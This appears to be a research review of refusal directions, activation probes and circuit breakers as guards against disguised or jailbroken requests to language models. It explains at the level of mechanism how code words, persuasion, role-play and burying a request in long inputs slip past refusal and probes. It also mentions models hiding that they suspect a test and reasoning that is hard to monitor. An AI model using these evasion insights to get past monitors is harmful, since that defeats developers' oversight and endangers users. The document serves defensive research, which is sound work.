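When a user sends a message, the chat software adds a few fixed tokens after it to mark where the reply begins. These template tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ, because attention lets them draw on the whole message. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded those activations in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and took the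 difference between the two averages:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

This difference, r, is the refusal direction. If an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for questions about umbrellas and (1, 1) for everything else, r would be (2, 0). The researchers calculated a candidate direction for every layer and template token, then kept the one that best controlled refusal in a separate trial.

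To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, and r̂ · x measures how far x extends along it. In the example, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). When the researchers made this change at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding r to the activations instead caused refusals. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

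The method is still used, for example in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of vague requests or of tasks the model can't do. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

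It is also unclear what r represents. The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, but the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction could reflect harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

### Two explanations for a missed refusal

Yona and colleagues offer two explanations for why code words get past refusal. One is that the model checks whether to refuse before the code word has taken on its hidden meaning. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the most effective refusal direction comes from layer 12. At that layer, Patchscopes still mostly decoded the code word's activation as the surface word, and the hidden meaning became the main reading only in later layers. The researchers compare this to a software bug in which a program checks something that then changes before the program uses it.

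The other possible explanation is that the activation holds a mixture of the two meanings, with enough of the hidden one for the model to use in its answer but too little to trigger a refusal.

The two-number example can show how these differ. Suppose the model refuses if the rain-gear number is at least 0.7 when the model checks it, and can give umbrella advice if the number ends at 0.5 or more. Each layer adds 0.3 to the number in Ana's story, but might add 0.15 in a vaguer story and 0.4 in a more explicit one.

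| Story | Rain gear after layer 2 | Rain gear after layer 4 | If the check follows layer 2 | If the check follows layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.3 | 0.6 | Answers | Answers |
| Ana's | 0.6 | 1.2 | Answers | Refuses |
| Explicit | 0.8 | 1.6 | Refuses | Refuses |

With an early check, Ana gets her answer even though the number later climbs well past the threshold, so a guard that read the last layer would catch her. Only the vague story gets through a late check, and its number stays below 0.7 at every layer. To catch it, a guard would need a lower threshold, which would produce more false positives.

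The larger Gemma 3 models refused more often when extra context made the code plainer. This result fits both the strength explanation and the early-check explanation. Yona and colleagues count it in favour of strength, since more context would push a mixed meaning over the threshold. But the table shows the same pattern with an early check, where the explicit story gets a refusal because the meaning shifts sooner.

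The timing explanation also has a weakness, because it compares a refusal direction taken from the template tokens with Patchscopes readings taken from the code word. A template token could pick up "pouring" and "gust" directly from Ana's story, even if the model's representation of "violin" has not yet changed. The layer that supplies the most effective direction may not be the layer where the model finishes deciding. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found that across 15 models, the last template token began to reflect the model's own decision 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. In a model with 32 layers, that would be at about layer 13 at the earliest. The signal then kept growing almost to the last layer.

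Signs of harm build up late even in undisguised requests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the average reading along a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones. Activations tend to get larger from layer to layer, which may account for part of the rise. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), which covers smaller models, finds that a direction taken from an early layer doesn't work in late ones. A guard therefore can't simply reuse a layer 12 direction at layer 25.

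A direct test would replace the activation of "violin", one layer at a time, with the activation of "umbrella" from the same story told in plain words. If replacing it at early layers restored refusal but replacing it at later ones did not, timing would be the likelier cause.

### The argument for reading activations

Whichever explanation is right, the model has worked out something that its refusal failed to act on. Yona and colleagues recommend defences that follow the meaning of a text through all the layers, but they tested none. The argument for such defences rests on four premises:

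1. To answer usefully, the model has to recover the hidden concept.
2. A guard can read the recovered concept in the activations.
3. The concept looks much the same there whatever the disguise.
4. An attacker can't hide it from the guard without spoiling the answer.

If all four were true, one guard could catch the umbrella as a violin, as a Swahili word and as a string of cipher.

Models too weak to decode a code word or cipher mostly failed to answer the hidden request, which is good evidence that a model has to recover the concept to answer. The main exception is a job split across separate conversations. A guard that reads only the request could also miss the concept if the model recovers it while writing its reply.

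But the argument has a gap. The model needs the concept of an umbrella to explain how to mend Ana's "violin", though it doesn't need to represent umbrellas as forbidden. A guard can't have a separate detector for every possible topic, so most research has looked for a general signal of harmfulness in the activations. The model could give a good answer without producing that signal.

### Harm that the model represents but does not refuse

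Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, present the main evidence that a model's internal signal of harm can survive when refusal fails. They read activations at two points, the last token of the user's message and the last template token before the reply. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the first point resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but at the second they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The first activations seemed to track whether the request was harmful, and the second whether the model would refuse.

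Zhao and colleagues then built a harmfulness direction from the readings at the end of the message. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

To tell the two apart, they had the model judge a request instead of carrying it out. They told it that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

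The second half of that result is weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers posted *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply make words of refusal, such as "No", more likely. If so, the model would say "No" whether or not its assessment of the cake had changed. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a push towards refusing would not produce it.

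Mishra and colleagues found another problem with how Zhao's team collected harmful requests that a model accepted. Zhao's team had removed the template tokens, which reduces refusals. When Mishra's team repeated this on 18 models, most of the lost refusals had turned into incoherent text, not compliance. For Llama-3-8B, the supposedly accepted group grew from 39 requests to 226. Even so, Mishra's team also found, in their own tests on 15 models with the template kept, that the end of the message is a weak indicator of the model's decision and the last template token is a strong one.

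Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to jailbreaks that used added strings, persuasion or standard templates. All of these jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal high. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a similar result from a 2023 study, in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. That study covered only two kinds of jailbreak on one model, Vicuna.

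A broader study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), covered 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. It built a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless versions that kept most of the same words, so the direction is less likely to track only vocabulary. In most of the models it tested, successful jailbreaks had a clearly lower reading on this direction at the end of the message than the same requests without a jailbreak.

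However, the size of the fall in the reading didn't predict how often a method worked. Turning requests into poems lowered the reading more than almost any other method, but worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. One role-play prompt lowered it much less on Qwen 14B and worked on about 96% of requests.

These findings are compatible. Suppose harmless requests score 0.1 on harmfulness, plain harmful ones score 0.6, and a guard flags anything above 0.3. A jailbreak that lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4 weakens the signal by a third, but the guard still catches it. Jailbreaks may also differ in what they suppress. *HARC* (2026) reports that they weaken either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction before the reply begins, and that different classes of attack fall in separate regions when plotted along the two directions. A guard that measures harmfulness could catch attacks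 that weaken only refusal, but it would be less able to detect those that weaken harmfulness.

We don't know where code words would fall on that chart. Zhao's team didn't test them, and Ball's team left out Base64 and a simple letter-substitution cipher. If a code word's meaning forms late or stays mixed, the signal of harm might never reach full strength, rather than being suppressed.

### Do different attacks look alike inside the model?

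A guard trained on known jailbreaks is of limited use against new ones that look different in the activations. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found some evidence that different kinds of jailbreak change the activations in similar ways. For each kind, they averaged the change it made to a request's activation, then subtracted that average while the model processed other kinds of jailbreak that had previously worked. On Vicuna 13B, the success rate fell from 100% to an average of about 2%. Subtracting a random list of numbers of the same overall size reduced it only to 66%, so the effect didn't come only from disturbing the activations.

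Much of the subtraction's effect came from the harmfulness direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the vector before subtracting it, 48% of the attacks on Vicuna 13B still worked. Different jailbreaks therefore seem to suppress the model's representation of harmfulness and to have some other effect in common as well.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) had less encouraging results in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes on five open models to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods they had trained on. When the researchers held out one method at a time for testing, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe, compared with 50% for random guessing. The highest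 figures came from a Mistral model without specific safety training.

This is only indirect evidence about guards. Every attempt in the collection contained a harmful request, so the probes had to learn what makes an attack succeed rather than what makes a request harmful. Two attacks could defeat refusal in different ways and still leave the same sign of a harmful subject in the model's internal states. Ball's results are also less contradictory than they seem, since pushing a model back towards refusal could stop many attacks even if they had avoided refusal in different ways.

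Kumar and Ahuja examined successful jailbreaks one at a time. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into components, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Their method looks for a few components, at particular tokens, that make the model refuse again when reset to their values in the plain request. On Llama 3.1 8B, this took about six changes on average, while earlier methods often still failed after 20.

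Two changes in a middle layer were enough to make the model refuse one role-play attack. One strengthened a component that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a component that responds to harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack had both suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. A guard that looked only for signs of harm would miss the second effect.

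The method shows that certain changes are enough to restore refusal, but not that they reverse what the attack did. Other sets of changes might work equally well. In an early layer, one of the changes that restored refusal strengthened a component associated with harmless questions, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also counted refusal as restored once the reply's first token matched the first token of the original refusal.

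Even if disguises do look alike, an attacker may be able to make one that looks different. A guard reads only certain features of an activation, and the model may be able to answer without them, so hiding a concept from the guard may not spoil the answer. Ball's jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness reading and still obtained answers, although nobody had designed them to fool a guard. Only attacks aimed at a particular guard can show how much answer quality an attacker would have to give up to evade it.

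### Does a guard catch more than refusal does?

A guard is useful only if it catches harmful prompts that the model doesn't already refuse. To test for this, Mishra and colleagues tried 38 ways of detecting harmful prompts from activations on the 15 models. Their test set had 1,712 harmful prompts, reworded with slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak templates, and 536 harmless prompts, many of them made to sound alarming. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5% of them, so a guard couldn't score well just by flagging more prompts.

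One of the guards was Latent Guard, proposed by Zhao and colleagues. It checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or the average for harmless ones.

| Method | Harmful prompts caught (median of 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the message | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, which reads only text | 40% |

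Reading just before the reply looks best, but the signal there may only be a copy of the model's decision. Mishra and colleagues checked this by comparing pairs of models, A and B, on the prompts that one refused and the other answered:

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Here π(A) is the chance that a guard reading model A scores a prompt A refused higher than a prompt A answered. π(B) is the same for model B. If the two guards always gave identical scores and π(A) were 0.7, π(B) would be 0.3, because the prompts A refused are exactly those B answered. Π would then be zero. If each guard's scores instead tracked its own model's refusals, both π(A) and π(B) could be 0.7, and Π would be 0.4.

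Just before the reply, Π was 0.42 for Latent Guard, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. At the end of the message, it was between 0.05 and 0.15 for every guard. Of the 38 guards, those with a Π of at least 0.25 caught between 4 and 10 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3. The guards that improved most on refusal were therefore less independent of the model's own decision.

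The scoring method also accounted for part of the gain. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that were counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, toned-down answers or refusals without a stock phrase. A guard that flagged these prompts was therefore detecting near-refusals more often than successful attacks.

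The results varied by type of disguise. Models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument. Most of the guards that read activations caught more, up to 26% when they read them at the end of the message. But on each of three models, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive requests got past Llama Guard 3 and both versions of Latent Guard, and the model answered them.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same examples using only a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. It caught 33% of harmful prompts, while a simple probe of the model's activations at the end of the message caught 31%. On these prompts, the activations added little to what a program could get from the words.

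Code words could give a different result, because the words of Ana's message reveal much less than slang or a misspelling does. But Mishra's test included no code words, and its guards read only the last token of the message and the last template token. If the hidden meaning is clearest at "violin" itself, none of the 38 guards would have read it there.

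## How do probes on activations work, and what do they catch?

A probe can score every token, so it can read the activation at "violin" as well as those at the end of Ana's message. In published tests, probes catch many attacks using very little compute, but there is much less evidence on whether they catch code words.

### From an activation to a score

The simplest design is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

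score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A standard function then turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The probe flags the token if p is above a threshold that the operator chooses.

In the two-number example, suppose the weights are −2 for the instrument number and +3 for the rain-gear number, and the constant is −1. "Violin" starts at (1, 0), which gives a score of −3 and a probability of 5%. In Ana's story, it is at (0.2, 1.2) after four layers, so the score is −0.4 + 3.6 − 1 = 2.2 and the probability is 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the probe would flag the word in Ana's story but not in a concert review where the activation stayed near its starting point.

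Developers label a large number of exchanges as harmful or harmless and record the model's activations for each. A program then adjusts the probe's weights until the probe's probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model doesn't change. If all the harmful examples use the word "umbrella", the probe will catch Ana's message only if her "violin" is close to "umbrella" in the features that the weights measure.

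A probe can also read several layers at once by joining their activations into one long list. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer of the model and found that more attacks got through when they read fewer. Reading every layer could help with code words, since the developers don't have to guess which layer the hidden meaning emerges in.

The arithmetic is cheap because each number in the list needs only one multiplication and one addition. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the paper counts 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each:

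2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or two per parameter, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

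### Why developers smooth and weight the scores

A probe that runs while the model writes a reply produces a new score at every token, and one mistaken flag can cut off a harmless answer. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, so the single high score is not enough to cause a flag. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 have a higher average, although none of them stands out. In use, the system replaces this with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because that requires storing only one number.

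Smoothing could make a probe miss a request disguised by a single word. If "violin" stood for "umbrella" and the hidden meaning showed only at "violin", averaging over the surrounding tokens could hide the signal. The signal would survive if attention also carried that meaning to "ribs", "mend" and the words of the reply.

Another problem is that each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two training examples begin with the same sentence about Ana leaving the office in the rain. One then asks how to mend her violin and is labelled "harmful", while the other asks for a title for the story and is labelled "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probability of harm for the shared sentence towards 50%, although nothing in it is forbidden.

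To avoid this, the developers give each token's error a weight that depends on its smoothed score z:

weight of token t = e^(z(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z(s)/τ), summed over all scored tokens s

They set τ, which controls how concentrated the weights are, to 1. If three tokens have scores of −3, −1 and 2, their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening sentence a low score with almost no penalty if it gives a high one later. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the token with the highest score, so training mainly lowers that score. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most.

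### A probe as the first stage

The probe in these experiments read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got through. The probe outperformed a small separate classifier and almost matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless science questions more often.

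Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. The probe and that classifier also agreed less on how to rank the attacks than the two text classifiers did, so the probe seems to pick up different information. That information might be easier to find in activations than in text. But the probe uses activations from Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku 4.5, so it may simply benefit from the larger model's better understanding of the text.

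The probe's training labels may limit how well it handles requests that use code words. The labels came from a text classifier, also built from Sonnet 4. If that classifier labels a disguised request as harmless, training pushes the probe to do the same. Labels taken directly from the synthetic examples worked about as well, and these can be correct by construction.

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second stage is a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two scores:

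final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −2, the result is 0.75. The developers ran the system on live traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the safeguards already in use. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in every 110 exchanges that the probe forwarded.

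Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on this system. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found about 1.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be:

e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48

A result this good would occur about half the time even if the probe added no protection. The reduction in computation is much better established, since the new system needs about an eighth as much.

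### Why most refusals could still be mistakes

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million exchanges. Suppose ten of the million are harmful and the system catches all ten. The other 490 refusals are mistakes, so 98% of the refused exchanges are harmless, even though the system refuses fewer than one in 2,000 harmless exchanges.

The number of harmful exchanges isn't public. If 400 of the 500 refused exchanges were harmful, only 100 refusals would be mistaken. The refusal rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of mistaken refusals.

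The same arithmetic is why the probe doesn't decide alone which exchanges to refuse. It flags 55,000 of every million exchanges for a second check, and refusing them all would block at least 54,990 harmless exchanges to stop at most ten harmful ones. This error rate is acceptable in a first stage because most of the mistakes only lead to a second check.

### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues describe Google's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use only activations from one middle layer as the model processes the user's input, so they can't detect a hidden meaning that emerges in later layers or in the reply. The researchers tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts inputs of around a million tokens.

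Inputs of that length defeat a probe that averages its scores over the whole text. Suppose a forbidden request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and all other tokens score −1. In a message of 60 tokens, the average is (200 − 10)/60, or about 3.2. If someone buries the same request in a million tokens of computer code, the average is almost exactly −1.

Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the buried request, but it also means that any one of a million tokens can trigger a false alarm. As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens, with weights learned in training, and then uses the highest of these averages.

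| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with learned weights over the whole input | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The selected probe learned only from short inputs. Training a probe directly on long ones also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

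Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold for flagging by weighting each kind of error. Flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack and 25 times as much as flagging a harmless question about security. Ordinary traffic gets the most weight because it is so much more common than attacks.

They also use two thresholds instead of one. The system allows an input that scores below the lower threshold, blocks one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between, about 8% of cases, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. Unlike Anthropic's system, this system can block a request on the probe's score alone.

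### Finding the harmful part of a session

When a model works as an agent, one session can contain hundreds of harmless steps and a few harmful ones. A monitor that flags the whole session may do so too late, or may keep blocking after the model has refused. The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI published in November 2026, is meant to find the individual harmful steps. It reads one layer of the company's Beam model and condenses the activation at each token into 64 numbers. It uses these to update a running memory of 128 numbers, so the score at each token can reflect earlier tokens.

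The researchers had language models divide more than 50,000 training conversations into chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation, and label about a million chunks as harmful or harmless. A probe trained on these labelled chunks scored 0.90 at finding harmful requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same design trained with one label per conversation scored 0.64, although it was slightly better at identifying which conversations contained any harm.

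The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a text monitor using Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, and on whole sessions it did only slightly better than the text monitor.

| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
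| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's higher rate of flags on harmless chunks doesn't explain its whole lead. When the researchers compared the two monitors over the same range of false positive rates, up to 10%, the probe scored 0.88 and Kimi K3 scored 0.78. Some of the probe's false alarms may also be correct. It flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of the chunks in harmless sessions. When the researchers read the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many appeared to contain harm that the labels had missed.

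The comparison also favours the probe because the same process labelled its training data and the test. The probe had therefore seen a million examples of how that process applies the rules, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and a single attempt at each chunk. On requests from CyberSecEval, a separate test collection, text monitors did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false positives. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged about 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one, though Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole while the probe scored every token.

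Alerts can also come too late. In 795 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, or 28%, the first alert came after the first harmful chunk, and another 168 sessions had no alert. If the first harmful chunk was an action, it might have done damage before any alert.

The probe cut the estimated success rate of the replayed attacks to 0.56%, but those attacks were not designed to evade it. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, developed them against Beam without feedback from the probe, so it adapted them only to get past Beam's refusals. Even so, 16 of the 88 forbidden goals had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. Before the probe was added, 77 goals had at least one successful attack. An attacker who could find and reuse the best attack for each goal would therefore succeed on 18% of the goals, far more than the 0.56% figure suggests.

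Running the probe also slowed the system. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the system's output by 0.6% when it ran on its own processor. When it shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

All three systems learn what harmful exchanges look like as a whole. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method meant to separate what a prompt asks for (the goal) from how it asks (the framing). For example, a user could ask directly how to mend an umbrella, or ask for a film scene in which a repairer explains it to an apprentice. These prompts have the same goal but different framings. Changing the scene so that the repairer explains how to tune a piano would keep the framing but change the goal.

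The researchers had GPT-4.1 write thousands of prompts that varied one of the two and kept the other fixed. They then trained a small network to turn a model's activation into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training rewards the network for three things:

- Prompts with the same goal get similar goal lists, and prompts with the same framing get similar framing lists.
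- The two lists overlap as little as is practical.
- The two lists together contain enough information to rebuild the original activation.

The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It takes about 1,200 harmless prompts, finds the main directions in which their framings vary, and measures how much of a new prompt's framing lies outside those directions:

anomaly score = ‖z − (the part of z along the usual directions)‖²

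Here z is the new prompt's framing list after rescaling. If z were (3, 4) and harmless framings varied only in the first number, the leftover part would be (0, 4) and the score would be 16. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score is higher than about 95% of harmless prompts would get.

The better version of FrameShield classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly on eight open models with up to 13 billion parameters. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, classified 59% to 75% correctly. These are useful gains, but the threshold alone would flag around 50,000 of every million harmless prompts, so FrameShield would need a second stage.

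The separation is also far from complete. In Llama-3-8B, framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing list, and goal accounted for 18%. Farzam and colleagues argue that some overlap is unavoidable because not every goal makes sense in every framing.

FrameShield is a poor match for Ana's message. Her framing is ordinary, since people often explain how something broke before asking how to fix it, but she hides her goal. The goal list might be more useful if the one for her message came out close to the one for "How do I mend an umbrella?", but the researchers didn't test code words.

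### What these tests reveal about disguised requests

| System | Attacks in the tests | Did they include re-encoded requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Any method the testers chose | Testers could use them, but the paper gives no separate results |
| Gemini probes | Published jailbreaks, buried requests, attacks rewritten as narratives | Only the narratives come close |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Persuasion, rewording and automated search | No separate results |
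| FrameShield | The same goal in different framings | No |

Constitutional Classifiers++ probably faced the most relevant attacks, because testers had used metaphors and substituted words against Anthropic's earlier system and had good reason to try them again. The low number of vulnerabilities is therefore some evidence that the whole system resists such attacks. It doesn't show whether the probe or the text classifier was responsible, or how many disguised requests got through without amounting to a high-risk vulnerability.

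Google's test comes closest to directly measuring how disguising a request affects a probe. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as a narrative containing the request, and checked that the model's response was still harmful. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks in their original wording and 42.5% of the narratives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text, missed the same share of the originals but only 20.7% of the narratives.

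The activations may still have contained the information. A version of the same probe that used the highest single-token scores, instead of averages over ten tokens, missed only 23.0% of the narratives. Averaging may therefore be part of the problem, because it dilutes a brief signal, such as one that might occur at the word "violin". But this version also flagged 12.8% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the averaging version and 14.1% for Flash, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more readily.

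A narrative also differs from a code word because it can still name the forbidden subject somewhere, while Ana's message never does. None of the four studies reports how often a probe catches a request that uses an ordinary word in place of the forbidden one throughout.

### How developers guard models in late 2026

By January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed systems that use a probe first and a language model for the harder cases, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review. Others have followed, and Alfano and colleagues cite work published that autumn on activation monitors at OpenAI and on monitors that the research company Goodfire built for Kimi K3. Alfano and colleagues have also added their own probe to two widely used programs for running open-weight models, so operators of these models no longer have to build all of the monitoring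 software themselves.

Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met its goal of building an automated internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. The comparison used bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Developers can now find and fix more weaknesses before release, but a well-funded attacker could presumably automate the search too.

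Even so, Anthropic doesn't consider its filters good enough for its next models. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also argues in the essay that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

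Newer models are also harder to monitor through their text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. A model might write "the violin here seems to be an umbrella", which would expose Ana. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey is mainly concerned with misconduct by the model itself, but text monitors face the same difficulty when a model decodes a code word without writing out the step.

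A probe gives only a score for whatever it learned to detect, so some researchers translate activations into text, which could name a concept that nobody had thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model to do this. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

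Suppose the first copy described the activation of Ana's "violin" as "a stringed instrument". The second would probably rebuild the activation of an ordinary violin, which wouldn't match the original. If the description also mentioned shelter from the rain, the rebuilt activation would be closer to the original, so training should favour descriptions that include the hidden meaning. The method has recovered facts that a text only implies, such as a user's occupation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it also revealed cases in which the model had concluded that it was being tested but hadn't said so.

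However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. The descriptions also take a lot of compute. The copy that writes them is as large as the guarded model, so a 50-token description of one activation takes about as much compute as 50 tokens of an ordinary reply. Describing every token would take too much compute, but an operator could use a small, fast probe to find suspicious exchanges and then describe a few tokens from each.

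Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey thinks they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

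## Can the model be changed so that a disguised request gets the same treatment as a plain one?

A probe only reads the model's activations. Developers can also change the model's computation, by training it further or editing its activations as it runs, so that Ana's question about her "violin" gets the same refusal as a question about an umbrella. These methods leave the model's knowledge in place, whereas removing dangerous material from the training data is meant to stop the model from learning it.

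### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a way to interrupt a model as it begins to produce harmful content. They train the model further on harmful and harmless text and compare its activations with those of a frozen copy. On harmful text, the training penalises any similarity to the old direction:

harmful loss = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

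Here cos is the cosine similarity, so the loss reaches zero once the two activations are at right angles. On harmless text, the training penalises any movement:

harmless loss = ‖h_new − h_old‖

The total is a weighted sum of the two, and the weight shifts from the harmful term towards the harmless one as training goes on.

In the two-number example, suppose the frozen copy represents a plain umbrella question as (0, 1), and training so far has moved the new activation to (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is 0.8. The loss falls fastest in the direction (0.48, −0.36), and adding that step gives (1.08, 0.44), which lowers the cosine to about 0.38. The same training has also moved an ordinary violin question from (1, 0) to (1.3, −0.4), a distance of 0.5. A step of length 0.2 straight back takes it to (1.18, −0.24) and cuts the distance to 0.3. Real training adjusts the model's weights, which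 affect both questions, so it can't move each activation separately like this and has to find weights that satisfy both loss terms.

After enough training, harmful content produces activations that the later layers can't use, and the model tends to write broken text instead of instructions. The method might carry over to new disguises because it acts on the representation of the harmful content, whatever wording led to it. The model should also write broken text for Ana's request if "violin" has moved close to "umbrella" in the layers that the training altered, but it may not if the hidden meaning forms in later layers.

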